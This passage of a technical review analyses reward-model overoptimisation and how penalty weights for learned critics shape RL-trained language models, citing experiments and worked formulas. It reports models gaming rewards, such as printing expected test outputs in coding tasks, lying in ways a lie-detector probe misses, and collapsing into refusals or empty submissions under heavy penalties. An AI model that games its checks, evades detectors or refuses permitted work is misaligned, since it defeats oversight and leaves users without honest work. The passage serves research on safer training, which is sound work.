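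They then trained a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 policy with PPO to maximise a proxy's score, and tracked the gold score as the policy moved away from its starting point. Most runs had no KL penalty. The gold score rose and then fell, and one formula fitted the curves well. If $D$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained and initial policies, the gain in gold reward is

$$G(D) = D\,(a - b\ln D).$$

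The coefficient $a$ sets the initial gain and $b$ sets how quickly further optimisation erodes it. (Gao and colleagues call them $\alpha$ and $\beta$, but $\beta$ already means the KL weight here.) Setting the derivative to zero gives the peak:

$$D^{*} = e^{a/b-1}, \qquad G(D^{*}) = b\,D^{*}.$$

The gain returns to zero at $e$ times that distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak. These curves use invented coefficients, with $a = 0.5$ in both:

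| KL divergence | Gold gain, $b = 0.20$ | Gold gain, $b = 0.15$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| 20 | 0.90 | 1.23 |
| 50 | 0.77 | 1.46 |
| 100 | 0.39 | 1.55 |
| 150 | −0.01 | 1.52 |
| 200 | −0.42 | 1.45 |

Reducing $b$ by a quarter moves the peak from a KL divergence of 20 to 106, because the peak depends exponentially on $a/b$. In the reinforcement learning runs, $a$ hardly depended on the proxy's size, while $b$ fell smoothly as the proxy grew. A policy could therefore be optimised much further against a larger reward model before its gold score peaked. But a developer needs gold scores to fit the coefficients, so the formula alone can't locate the peak for a new critic. It also fails very close to the starting point, where it implies an infinite slope.

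Gao and colleagues link the two coefficients to different causes. Suppose the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. Choosing responses with high proxy scores then selects partly for positive noise, so the proxy overstates the improvement, but the expected gold score still rises with the proxy score. They think this accounts for much of the shortfall captured by $a$. It does not explain the later decline, which they attribute mostly to responses unlike the proxy's training data. The harm critic at the start of this section shows that a decline can happen without unfamiliar responses, because its score is a yes-or-no verdict and a second reward favours the responses it misses.

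More preference data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Policy size mattered surprisingly little. A six-billion-parameter policy gained less than the smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

In experiments by Gao and colleagues, adding a KL penalty acted like stopping the run early. It limited how far the policy moved from its starting point but didn't improve the gold score at a given distance. They warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings.

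The gold model is also a neural network trained on human preferences, so the experiment can't detect mistakes the gold model shares with human judges. All the main experiments used one set of prompts and GPT-3 models, which Gao and colleagues considered too weak to manipulate a reward model strategically. They advise against extrapolating the curves to more capable systems.

### What later experiments add

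The rise and fall occurs with direct preference optimisation (DPO) as well as PPO. DPO trains a policy on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, without a separate reward model and usually without new responses from the policy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits DPO and similar methods when GPT-4's judgments serve as the gold score. The formula's prediction error was half that of a quadratic curve.

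The pattern also appears when a judge grades responses against a written list of criteria. In the medical experiment in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the gold score on an unfamiliar benchmark peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and had fallen by step 600, even though the proxy score had risen to 72%. In the science experiment, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, the achievable gain grows roughly as

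$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\,K)}.$$

A small KL budget $K$ limits the gain by restricting how far the policy can move. Once $K$ exceeds roughly $\log M$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, the amount of data limits the gain, and moving the policy further mostly risks overoptimisation. Collecting ten times as many comparisons therefore adds only about 2.3 to the useful KL budget. If the same logic applies to a harm critic, collecting more labels is a slow way to make a weaker KL penalty safe.

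They tested the law with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. The law fit well, but with the smallest proxy its fit was statistically indistinguishable from that of plain $\log M$, so the exact shape is uncertain. They also selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model instead of running reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than selection for the same gain, so the numerical budgets don't apply to reinforcement learning.

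All of these studies optimised the flawed score as the main reward. A penalty works differently if its score cannot fall below zero. Once all the policy's responses score zero, the penalty no longer changes the policy, whereas an unbounded reward can keep making its responses stranger. The task reward still changes the policy, however, and determines which of the bad responses that the critic fails to penalise become more common.

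### Retraining the critic between rounds

One remedy is to retrain the critic on new labels for the current policy's responses. Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict that if the policy covers the distance $D$ in $k$ equal steps, with a new reward model for each step, the gold gain increases by $b\,D\ln k$. This assumes that the coefficients stay the same and that the distances add up.

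Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four such rounds. In each round, they used a seven-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges to label pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions. They then trained a small proxy and used PPO to train a 410-million-parameter policy. They repeated most settings with eight random seeds.

The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed over the rounds, mostly in the first three, but some overoptimisation remained after the fourth. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero beyond a KL divergence of about 200. With retraining and the policy restarted, the gold score stayed positive even at high divergence.

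Training each reward model on the pooled data from all rounds worked much better than using only the newest data or a sample of constant size. Restarting the policy from its original checkpoint also worked much better than continuing from the previous round's policy, which often couldn't recover once it had overoptimised. Gao and colleagues' prediction assumes something closer to continuing, so the poor result from continuing counts somewhat against the prediction. The test wasn't clean, because each round ran for 6,000 steps with a weak KL penalty, long enough to overoptimise. Combining the reward models from different rounds, a remedy discussed later, came close to the results of pooling the data only when the models were larger.

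Retraining a critic helps only if the new labels come from a source more reliable than the critic itself. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026) reports that a frozen judge of generated images agreed less with an outside panel as the generator moved away from its starting point. The researchers then updated the judge after each of five training rounds, using new images labeled with the judge's own verdicts. Each update helped briefly, but the best correlation with the panel within a round fell from 0.50 to 0.19.

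### When the audit gets worse and the critic does not

A developer might also retrain a critic that doesn't need it. In the table at the start of this section, the detection rate collapsed even though the critic was unchanged. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (Cieślak and Łubiński, 2026) shows how a common way of checking critics can make this effect look like a fault in the critic.

Suppose a response succeeds only if it is both harmless and helpful. A developer checks the harm critic by asking how often it ranks a successful response above a failed one, drawing both from the current policy. This probability is the area under the curve, or AUC. A value of 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 means chance. If $q$ is the share of failed responses that are harmless but unhelpful, then

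$$\mathrm{AUC} = (1-q)\,A_{\text{own}} + q\,A_{\text{cross}}.$$

Here $A_{\text{own}}$ measures how well the critic separates successes from harmful responses, and $A_{\text{cross}}$ measures how well it separates successes from harmless but unhelpful responses. The critic is only meant to do the first. A perfect yes-or-no harm critic has $A_{\text{own}} = 1$ and $A_{\text{cross}} = 0.5$, so its measured AUC is $1 - q/2$. As the policy learns to avoid harm, $q$ approaches 1 and the perfect critic's AUC falls toward 0.5, which is chance.

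Cieślak and Łubiński observed this effect in a critic that checked whether answers to grade-school mathematics problems were in the required format. As DPO raised the policy's success rate from 30% to 65%, the critic's measured AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.51. It still separated correct answers from badly formatted ones almost as well as before (0.995, down from 0.997). On the same kind of audit, the AUC of a feasibility critic for engine designs fell from 0.80 to 0.51, although the critic still recognised infeasible designs well.

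In another experiment, retraining the critic in response to the misleading audit made it worse. Language models proposed programs for processing heart recordings, and the critic checked whether each program met limits on time and memory. The critic was essentially perfect before retraining. The table covers programs from a Llama model. It gives the critic's AUC on the original model's programs after retraining on the improved policy's output, for two types of classifier.

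| Retraining data | Neural network | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| New programs, labelled by overall success | 0.883 | 0.567 |
| New programs, labelled by whether they met the limits | 0.999 | 0.765 |
| The same labels, plus programs from the original model | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Correct labels weren't always enough, because the improved policy produced too few violations for the critic to learn from. Restoring older examples solved the problem. When Cieślak and Łubiński chose among 16 candidate programs using the critics retrained on overall success, violations of the limits rose by 1 to 6 percentage points.

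A falling AUC can also be a sign of real exploitation. In a separate test, an optimiser found engine designs that the critic rated 99.99% feasible when only 1.8% were. The audit can't distinguish the two cases, so a developer has to test the critic on examples of the fault it is meant to detect. The retraining experiments used small classifiers and one benchmark, and they didn't continue training a policy against the retrained critic. The formula is exact, but the size of the damage for a large harm classifier is unknown.

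### Detection rate and deception

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, varied a critic's detection rate and measured the effect on the policy. Their critic was a linear probe that detected lies from the activations of Llama-3.1-8B. They applied it to about 65,000 conversations, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer, and simulated human preferences based on its verdicts. An undetected lie was worth 2, a truthful answer 1, and a detected lie −1.

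With GRPO, deception fell sharply as the detection rate rose. More than 85% of the policy's answers were deceptive at detection rates below about 0.7, but the policy was mostly honest at high rates. With DPO, deception fell more gradually and was below 25% at realistic detection rates. Cundy and Gleave attribute the difference to exploration, because GRPO scores new responses from the policy while DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs.

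The value of 0.7 is higher than we would expect from the average rewards. If the detector caught every lie with the same probability $t$, lying would earn $2(1-t) - t = 2 - 3t$ on average, which is more than the 1 earned by a truthful answer only when $t$ is below one third. The gap suggests that the detector's misses weren't random, which fits the previous section's finding that the structure of errors matters more than their rate.

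With a detection rate of about 0.7, strengthening the KL penalty also reduced deception towards zero, while weakening it made most answers deceptive. With a detection rate of about 0.9, the penalty's strength had much less effect. A stronger penalty favoured honesty because it kept the policy close to the reference model, which was already fairly honest.

In this experiment, the detector shaped the preference labels and GRPO optimised a reward model trained on those labels, so the detector didn't penalise the policy directly. A more accurate reward model generally led to more deception at the same detection rate. A direct penalty would apply the detector's output exactly, so it might need a detection rate above 0.7, though this is a guess. Cundy and Gleave used one dataset and expect the exact threshold to differ on others.

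### Critics that stay accurate

Many learned critics remain reasonably reliable when a policy is trained against them. In one study reviewed by Gupta and Joshi, the policy exploited a verifier that writes out its judgment but not one that only outputs a classification. In another, unit tests that accepted some wrong programs inflated the training reward by about 8 points, but the policy did not learn to depend on these errors, and its accuracy on new problems was almost unchanged.

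Making a critic larger protects it from exploitation less reliably than Gao and colleagues' curves suggest. They compared models from one family trained on the same data, whereas Gupta and Joshi compared language-model judges from different developers and found that larger ones weren't consistently harder to fool. A critic can also be exploited after passing an adversarial test. One reward model for reasoning steps resisted attacks that used its gradients, but a policy trained against it exploited it.

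Critics seem to stay accurate longest when the policy rarely produces responses that gain reward from the critic's errors, and when the critic's training data cover the responses the policy moves towards. A KL penalty can help with both by keeping the policy near familiar responses. This pattern comes from comparing separate studies, and no experiment has varied these properties one at a time for a harm critic.

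Some critics may seem to stay accurate only because training against them was too short. A test that stopped at step 200 would have missed each of the following failures. In *Rubric Dropout*, the medical gold score began to fall around step 240. In Gupta and Joshi's review, scores from a rule-based logic checker diverged from true performance after about step 250, and scores from the verifier that writes out its judgment diverged near step 450.

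## How does the size of the penalty weight change what the policy learns?

A developer whose critic misses too many harmful responses might raise the penalty weight. This increases the penalty for harmful responses the critic catches, but also for harmless ones it flags by mistake. Whether this helps depends on how often the critic misses harmful responses and flags harmless ones, and on how much task reward each kind of response earns.

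### The workable range of weights

An example with invented numbers shows where the limits lie. Suppose a policy can answer a prompt in three ways. An objectionable answer earns a task reward of $b$, an acceptable answer earns a smaller reward $u$, and a refusal earns 0. The critic has detection rate $d$ and false alarm rate $f$, and it never flags a refusal. Each flag costs $\lambda$, so the average net rewards are

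$$\text{objectionable: } b-\lambda d, \qquad \text{acceptable: } u-\lambda f, \qquad \text{refusal: } 0.$$

The acceptable answer beats the objectionable one only if $\lambda(d-f) > b-u$, and it beats the refusal only if $\lambda f < u$. If $d$ is larger than $f$, the weight must therefore satisfy

$$\frac{b-u}{d-f} \;<\; \lambda \;<\; \frac{u}{f}.$$

Below this range the objectionable answer earns the most, and above it the refusal does. The range exists only if the lower limit is smaller than the upper one, which means $f(b-u) < u(d-f)$. This simplifies to

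$$\frac{d}{f} > \frac{b}{u}.$$

The left side is how many times as often the critic flags an objectionable answer as an acceptable one, and the right side is how many times as much task reward the objectionable answer earns. With $b = 1$ and $u = 0.6$, the critic's ratio must exceed 1.67. The table gives the limits for three critics.

| Critic | $d$ | $f$ | $d/f$ | Weight must exceed | Weight must stay below |
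|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 | 0.5 | 6 |
| Mediocre | 0.6 | 0.3 | 2 | 1.33 | 2 |
| Poor | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.25 | 4 | 1.5 |

A wide range of penalty weights works with the accurate critic. With the mediocre critic, a weight of 1 is too low and a weight of 2.5 is too high. No weight works with the poor critic, because the lower limit on the weight is above the upper limit. Objectionable answers earn the most up to a weight of 2 and refusals earn the most beyond it, so the acceptable answer never earns the most.

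The poor critic fails even though its Youden's index, $J = d - f$, is positive at 0.1. A positive index is enough when the policy can only choose between good and bad responses, but this policy can also avoid the penalty by refusing.

A developer therefore can't judge whether a critic is usable from $J$ alone, because $J$ sets the lower limit on the weight and the false alarm rate sets the upper limit. A critic with $d = 0.4$ and $f = 0.1$ has $J = 0.3$ and works at any weight from 1.33 to 6. A critic with $d = 0.9$ and $f = 0.6$ has the same $J$ but no workable weight, even though it catches more than twice as many objectionable answers.

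Training normally uses one weight for every prompt, which further narrows the range of workable weights. Suppose the accurate critic flags half of the good answers to medical questions, perhaps because they mention doses and poisons. The upper limit on the weight for those questions falls from 6 to 1.2. A weight of 3 would then suit most prompts but reward the policy for refusing medical ones.

### How the KL penalty and the critic's noise enter

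The limits determine which response earns the most. How often the policy produces that response also depends on the KL weight $\beta$. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to give each kind of answer, $\beta = 0.1$, and each answer's penalty equals the average for its kind. The closed-form policy then gives acceptable, objectionable and refusing answers in these rounded percentages:

| Weight $\lambda$ | Accurate critic | Mediocre critic | Poor critic |
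|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 / 98 / 0 | 2 / 98 / 0 | 2 / 98 / 0 |
| 1 | 98 / 2 / 1 | 27 / 72 / 1 | 5 / 95 / 1 |
| 1.5 | 99 / 0 / 1 | 55 / 33 / 12 | 7 / 86 / 7 |
| 2 | 98 / 0 / 2 | 47 / 6 / 47 | 6 / 47 / 47 |
| 5 | 73 / 0 / 27 | 0 / 0 / 100 | 0 / 0 / 100 |

With the mediocre critic, the share of acceptable answers never exceeds 58%, even at penalty weights within the workable range, because the acceptable answer has such a small margin over the alternatives. The policy trained with the accurate critic refuses more than a quarter of the time at a weight of 5, even though that is below the limit of 6.

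The ratio $\lambda/\beta$ sets how strongly the critic's score influences the policy during training, so raising the weight $\lambda$ can make small scores matter that hardly did before. With $\beta = 0.1$, an error of 0.05 in the critic's score at a weight of 10 changes a response's odds by a factor of about 150, the same as an error of 0.5 at a weight of 1.

Neither limit depends on $\beta$, but a weight outside them does more harm when $\beta$ is smaller. With the mediocre critic and a weight of 2.2, just above the upper limit, lowering $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.01 cuts the share of acceptable answers from 35% to 0.2%. At a weight of 1.5, inside the range, the same change raises the share from 55% to 99%. These figures assume that the critic's average scores stay fixed as the policy changes.

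A higher weight also amplifies the critic's noise. Random errors reduce the effective penalty weight from $\lambda$ to $\lambda J$, so a developer might compensate by dividing the weight by $J$. For an effective weight of 1, this means 1.25 for the accurate critic, 3.33 for the mediocre one and 10 for the poor one. If the verdicts are yes or no and the errors are random, the penalty on acceptable answers then has a standard deviation of

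$$\lambda\sqrt{f(1-f)},$$

which comes to 0.38, 1.5 and 4.9. The task reward separates an acceptable answer from a refusal by only 0.6. To measure that difference equally well, training needs about 17 times as many acceptable answers with the mediocre critic as with the accurate one, and about 170 times as many with the poor critic.

At a weight of 3.33, more data wouldn't help the mediocre critic. The weight is above that critic's upper limit of 2, so the acceptable answer earns −0.4 on average and the refusal still earns more.

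### A coding experiment with four weights

In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of these limits with a learned critic. They trained Qwen3-8B to solve programming problems and penalised it for cheating, which meant recognising the visible test inputs and printing the expected outputs without solving the problem. The reward was $R - \lambda\psi$, where $R$ is 1 if the solution passes the visible tests and 0 if it fails, and $\psi$ is a critic's score between 0 and 1.

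Both kinds of critic were probes. The activation critic reads the model's activations as it writes the code. The self-report critic reads them after the model is given its finished code, a question about whether it responded truthfully, and the answer "Yes". This takes an extra pass through the model.

Each run lasted 120 steps of GRPO, with eight attempts at one problem per step. Every 20 steps, the policy attempted 60 held-out problems, and GPT-5.4 judged whether each passing solution was honest. Some runs used only ordinary problems, while others mixed in problems with a deliberately wrong visible test, which no honest solution can pass. All the held-out problems had correct tests.

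The table gives averages over steps 20 to 120. Cheating is a percentage of passing solutions, and honest passes are a percentage of all attempts.

| Weight | Training problems | Cheating, activation critic | Cheating, self-report critic | Honest passes, activation critic | Honest passes, self-report critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Mixed | 81.6 | 81.6 | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| 0.5 | Mixed | 81.3 | 52.5 | 9.5 | 17.3 |
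| 1 | Mixed | 29.8 | 38.8 | 23.1 | 20.7 |
| 10 | Mixed | 2.7 | 4.4 | 27.4 | 28.5 |
| 0 | Ordinary | 85.1 | 85.1 | 8.3 | 8.3 |
| 2 | Ordinary | 2.4 | 15.5 | 28.7 | 29.2 |
| 10 | Ordinary | 4.7 | 3.8 | 28.7 | 26.7 |

Over these 120 steps, weights of 2 and 10 nearly always worked, while weights of 0.5 and 1 often failed. The strong penalties also made the policy better at the task. Honest passes, which are solutions that also passed hidden tests, rose from 3–6% of attempts without a penalty to 16–17% with a weight of 2 or more. A newer version of the activation critic, fitted to more complete labels, did slightly better, with 1.5% cheating and 30.8% honest passes on ordinary problems at a weight of 10.

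Jiang and colleagues tested a weight of 2 only on ordinary problems and weights of 0.5 and 1 only on mixed ones, so the step from 1 to 2 also changes the training data. The figures above come from the main results table, and some of them differ from those in an appendix table. In the appendix, the cheating rate on ordinary problems is 93.4% without a penalty, and 2.8% instead of 15.5% with the self-report critic at a weight of 2. The 2.8% figure averages four runs instead of eight, so a few bad runs may account for the difference.

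The prompt also contributed a lot to the high rate of cheating without a penalty. It told the model to make the tests pass by any means necessary and said that printing the expected outputs would count as success. With an earlier prompt that lacked this permission, the model did not cheat in any of 160 attempts.

### Why weights of 1 or less can fail

The problems whose tests are wrong explain much of the failure at low weights. On these problems, an honest solution earns no task reward and a cheating one earns 1, so $b - u = 1$. The lower limit on the weight is therefore 1 divided by the gap between the critic's average scores for honest and cheating solutions.

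At a weight of 1, the activation critic gave cheating passes an average score of 0.89 and failed attempts 0.05, which puts the lower limit on the weight at about 1.2. The self-report critic's averages were 0.67 and 0.13, which puts its limit at about 1.9. A weight of 1 is below both limits. Even with a perfect critic, it would barely be enough, because cheating and honest failure would earn the same reward.

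A similar difficulty arises on ordinary problems that the policy can't solve. An honest pass always earns more than a cheating one, but honest attempts often fail. About 70% of attempts failed the visible tests even with the strong penalties.

But two results don't fit this account. At a weight of 0.5, the activation critic penalized cheating more heavily than the self-report critic did, with average scores of 0.88 and 0.69, yet the policies trained with it cheated more. Jiang and colleagues don't explain this. The gap persisted when they trained for longer. Over steps 140 to 240, cheating accounted for 95% of passes with the activation critic and 41% with the self-report critic.

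The other exception is at a weight of 1. In runs that continued to step 360, policies trained with the activation critic stopped cheating entirely and kept an honest pass rate of 21.3% over the last 100 steps. Those trained with the self-report critic still cheated in half of their passes. According to the scores above, cheating on a problem with a wrong test still earned about 0.11 under the activation critic, more than the −0.05 for a failed attempt.

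The ordinary problems in the mixture may be the reason. On those problems, an honest pass earned about 0.99 and a cheating pass 0.11, so the incentive to be honest was much larger than the incentive to cheat on the other problems. A policy that learned one habit for both kinds of problem would end up honest. This is a guess based on six runs per critic, and the outcomes varied widely.

### How small scores on honest code become large penalties

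At a penalty weight of 10, the trouble took longer to appear. Jiang and colleagues continued ten matched pairs of runs on ordinary problems, using the original versions of both critics. The figures are percentages of held-out attempts.

| Step | Honest passes, activation critic | Honest passes, self-report critic | Empty files, activation critic | Empty files, self-report critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
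| 120 | 24.3 | 18.5 | 26 | 41 |
| 240 | 26.7 | 7.2 | 17 | 74 |
| 360 | 21.8 | 2.2 | 21 | 90 |

Cheating stayed close to zero with both critics, but with the self-report critic the policy gradually stopped submitting any code. It submitted empty files, which amount to refusals in this task. A developer who watched only the cheating rate would have thought training was going very well.

The penalty on honest code explains the difference. Between steps 61 and 120, the self-report critic subtracted an average of 1.99 reward units from honest passing solutions, which corresponds to an average self-report score of about 0.2. Passing added only 1 unit. The activation critic subtracted an average of 0.05 units from honest passing solutions.

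Testing the critic as a yes-or-no classifier could easily fail to reveal this, because only 2.9% of honest passes scored 0.5 or more. A developer who put 0.029 into the formula $u/f$ would calculate an upper limit of about 34 and conclude that a weight of 10 was safe. But the penalty uses the full score on every solution, including scores below 0.5. $f$ therefore has to be the average score on acceptable responses, which lowers the limit to about 5.

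The runs at a weight of 2 fit this explanation. The self-report critic's average score on honest passes rose to 0.37 by the end of training, a penalty of about 0.75, so an honest pass still earned some reward. Over steps 260 to 360, honest passes averaged 16.8% with the self-report critic and 21.5% with the activation critic. That gap could be due to chance, because there were only seven pairs of runs.

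Three variations on the self-report penalty help test the explanation. All used a weight of 10 on ordinary problems, and the results cover steps 260 to 360.

| Self-report penalty | Runs | Honest passes (%) | Cheating (% of passes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8 | 6.2 | 0.6 |
| Critic refitted on more complete labels | 11 | 26.2 | 0.5 |
| Charges only the part of a score above 0.5 | 6 | 17.1 | 5.2 |
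| Standardised within each group of eight attempts | 3 | 2.7 | 0.0 |

Removing the penalty for scores below 0.5 preserved many more honest passes, as we would expect if those small scores caused the collapse, but it also led to somewhat more cheating. Refitting the critic worked better. The original labels had marked many failed shortcuts as honest, though Jiang and colleagues don't show how correcting those labels protected honest code.

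Standardising the scores didn't help. It subtracted the group's average from each score, divided by the spread, and penalised only positive results. Even when all eight solutions are honest, some score above average, and standardising can turn tiny differences between them into substantial penalties.

The penalty on honest attempts that fail also matters. In one of the ten runs with the activation critic, the policy submitted almost nothing but empty files from step 120 onward, even though that critic's average penalty on honest passes was tiny. In another, the policy submitted only empty files at step 120 but had largely recovered by step 240. The average covers only solutions that pass, so it leaves out the penalty the policy risks when it attempts a problem and fails.

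Suppose an honest attempt passes 30% of the time, with average penalty scores of 0.01 for a pass and 0.05 for a failure. An attempt then earns 0.3 on average before the penalty and has an average penalty score of 0.038. If an empty file has a penalty score of zero, an honest attempt earns more than an empty file only when the weight is below about 8, so a weight of 10 is too high. This estimate is rough because the 0.05 comes from runs at a weight of 1 and includes some failed shortcuts, but it suggests that a heavy penalty is most dangerous on problems the policy rarely solves.

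Jiang and colleagues also provide some evidence on $\lambda/\beta$. Most of their runs had $\beta = 0.1$, but some had $\beta = 0.0001$, which makes the ratio a thousand times larger at the same penalty weight. This hardly changed the results over the first 120 steps. With the activation critic, the lower $\beta$ gave 2.8% cheating instead of 4.7%, and 27.3% honest passes instead of 28.7%. With the self-report critic, it gave 2.1% cheating instead of 3.8%, and 29.3% honest passes instead of 26.7%.

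The closed form predicts that at $\beta = 0.0001$, a score difference of 0.0001 would change a response's odds by a factor of about 22,000. Runs of this length evidently stop far from the closed-form policy. In the runs that continued with the weaker KL penalty, the self-report critic's penalty on honest code reached 2.0 reward units, yet honest passes were still at 23.6%. So a penalty larger than the reward for passing doesn't always cause a collapse within the run. The ratio of the penalty weight to $\beta$ is still a good reason to expect trouble from small scores, but this experiment doesn't confirm how much.

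A text-based detector failed in a different way, because the policy learned to cheat in code that the detector no longer recognised.

### Which harms need a faulty critic

A perfect critic has $d = 1$ and $f = 0$, so the workable range of weights starts at $b - u$ and has no upper limit. Too small a weight can therefore fail with any critic. With a perfect critic, too large a weight can't make refusal the best response, because the critic never penalizes an acceptable answer. In the closed-form solution, the odds of an acceptable answer over a refusal are $e^{u/\beta}$ times the reference model's odds, whatever the weight. If a heavy penalty does harm when the critic is accurate, the harm must come from how training proceeds.

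*ReCrit* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that this happens. It trained models to answer a science question, receive a user's criticism, and then keep or change the answer. The reward was 1 for correcting a wrong answer and 0.6 for keeping a right one. The penalty was 1 for abandoning a right answer and an adjustable amount $w$ for staying wrong. The questions had definite answers, so labeling mistakes should have been rare.

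The model corrected its answer on 3.48% of questions with no penalty for staying wrong, and on 5.09% with a penalty weight of $w = 0.1$. At $w = 0.4$, corrections fell sharply and the model abandoned right answers more often. Xu and colleagues conclude that a heavy penalty teaches the model to change its answer when criticized, whether or not the criticism has merit.

The rewards explain only half of this. Let $p$ be the probability that the first answer is right, and $c$ the chance that changing a wrong answer produces the right one. Changing the answer then earns more than keeping it when

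$$(1-p)\,c\,(1+w) > 1.6\,p.$$

A larger $w$ makes it more attractive for the model to change its answers, so the model should abandon more right answers and correct more wrong ones. It did abandon more right answers, but it corrected fewer wrong ones. Something in the training process must have interfered, although the sweep had only three settings and doesn't show what.

Length penalties are the clearest example of a penalty that does harm even when the measurement is accurate, since a program can count tokens exactly. *Mitigating Overthinking through Reasoning Shaping* (Song, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports that the penalty starts to dominate once responses pass a certain length. Training then gradually collapses and accuracy slowly falls.

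In one experiment, researchers penalised the number of reasoning steps a model wrote, using keywords to mark where each step began. They sorted the steps into groups by length and gave each group its own penalty weight. When the shortest steps had the largest weight, accuracy rose steadily. They then reversed the order, giving the shortest group a weight of 1 and adding 0.05 for each longer group. Accuracy climbed faster, peaked early and then collapsed. By then the model was breaking its reasoning into ever shorter steps.

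Penalties on total length had similar side effects. A 14-billion-parameter model trained without a length penalty wrote about 27 steps per response. Two published length penalties raised that to 52 and 142 steps and lowered accuracy by one or two percentage points. One even made responses longer on average. Song and colleagues didn't vary the overall size of the penalty, so these results can't establish an upper limit on it. But they show that a small change in how a penalty is distributed can destabilise training even when there is no learned critic.

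These penalties also had errors. A token counter measures length perfectly, but the developer wants to remove wasted reasoning, and some correct answers need a lot of tokens. The counter therefore has a high false alarm rate as a detector of waste. The upper limit applies to it just as it does to a learned critic, because a genuine solution to a hard problem receives a large penalty and a short guess receives almost none.

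The same is true of the penalties in *RLNVR* (Krishnan and Evans, 2025). Krishnan and Evans trained a model with half a billion parameters to write social media posts. Posts typically earned between 0.1 and 0.8 for resembling earlier posts that had done well. Several penalties, most of them simple rules, lowered the reward for faults such as copying the prompt or repeating phrases. When the penalties added up, the model began echoing simple text and eventually repeated its own instructions. Krishnan and Evans cut the penalties by 60 to 75% and recommend keeping their maximum total below half of a typical positive reward.

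This evidence is weak because the project had no controlled comparison and its figures conflict. Krishnan and Evans give −0.85 both as the total that overwhelmed the rewards and as the reduced total after they cut it from −2.8. The individual penalties they list add up to between −0.85 and −1.0. A total of 0.85 also breaks their own rule, since half of a typical reward is at most 0.4.

The rule also leaves out how often the penalties misfire. With several penalties, the condition for an acceptable answer to beat a refusal becomes

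$$\sum_i \lambda_i f_i < u.$$

If each rule misfired on a fifth of good posts, penalties totalling 2.8 would lower a good post's reward by 0.56 on average, which is more than the 0.36 that posts received on average in one early batch. Penalties totalling 0.85 would lower it by only 0.17. A total of 0.85 could therefore be safe if the rules rarely misfire, but even a smaller total could be harmful with rules that misfire often.

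Training can also collapse without the penalty. Jiang and colleagues also trained a smaller Qwen model on short programming problems, ten times with the self-report penalty and ten times without it. In two of the runs without the penalty, the model collapsed until it solved almost nothing, compared with one of the runs at a weight of 10. Seven of the runs with the penalty ended with an honest policy, compared with one of the runs without it.

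One kind of harm, in which refusing or submitting nothing earns the most reward, therefore requires errors. These can come from a learned critic or from an exact rule that measures the wrong thing. A better critic raises the upper limit on the weight and can eventually remove it. But it can never bring the lower limit below $b - u$, so even a developer with an excellent critic has to check that the weight is high enough to remove the incentive for the bad behaviour.

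## Why can changing the weight have unexpected effects once advantages are normalised?

GRPO divides the net rewards in each group by their standard deviation, which rescales the critic's penalty. The workable range of weights in the previous section assumes that the penalty stays at the size the developer chose. The standard deviation depends on the penalty weight, the task rewards and the critic's scores in the group, so the same weight can have very different effects on different prompts.

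### Groups in which every response earns the same task reward

Suppose the policy writes four responses to a prompt and all four earn the same task reward. The critic scores them 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.2. The task reward disappears when GRPO subtracts the group mean, which leaves deviations of plus or minus $0.05\lambda$. Their standard deviation is also $0.05\lambda$, so

$$A = \frac{\pm 0.05\,\lambda}{0.05\,\lambda} = \pm 1.$$

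Normalisation cancels the penalty weight, so the advantages in this group are 1, −1, 1 and −1 whether the weight is 10 or 0.001. Lowering the weight to make the critic less important therefore has no effect, unless the weight is zero or so small that the constant added to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero, such as one millionth, becomes significant. Normalisation also cancels the size of the differences between the critic's scores, so scores of 0.101 and 0.102 would produce the same advantages.

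In a second group, two responses earn a task reward of 1, two earn 0, and the critic scores all four the same. The task rewards have a standard deviation of 0.5, compared with 0.005 for the penalties in the first group at a weight of 0.1. If GRPO only subtracted the mean, the second group's advantages would be 100 times as large as the first's. Because GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, both groups have advantages of plus or minus 1, and the critic's small preferences count as much as the difference between right and wrong answers.

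Groups with equal task rewards can be common. If the policy answers 95% of questions correctly and GRPO samples eight responses to each, about 66% of groups contain only correct answers ($0.95^8$), and the critic determines the whole update for those prompts. The same share of groups contains only wrong answers at a 5% success rate. At 50%, fewer than 1% of groups have equal task rewards. A reward model with continuous scores rarely produces exact ties, but the weight still nearly cancels whenever the task rewards in a group vary much less than the penalties.

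### A collapse that smaller coefficients did not prevent

*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) reports the most thorough test of this effect. Most of its 74 training runs used ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks in which the policy receives a reward of 10 for completing a task within 50 steps and 0 otherwise. Wang added a small reward for predicting the policy's next observation. A program scored each prediction's accuracy $\Phi_t$ from 0 to 1, and the policy received $\lambda(\Phi_t - \Phi_{t-1})$ at each step.

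This reward looks safe because the steps cancel when added up:

$$\sum_t \lambda\,(\Phi_t - \Phi_{t-1}) = \lambda\,(\Phi_T - \Phi_0).$$

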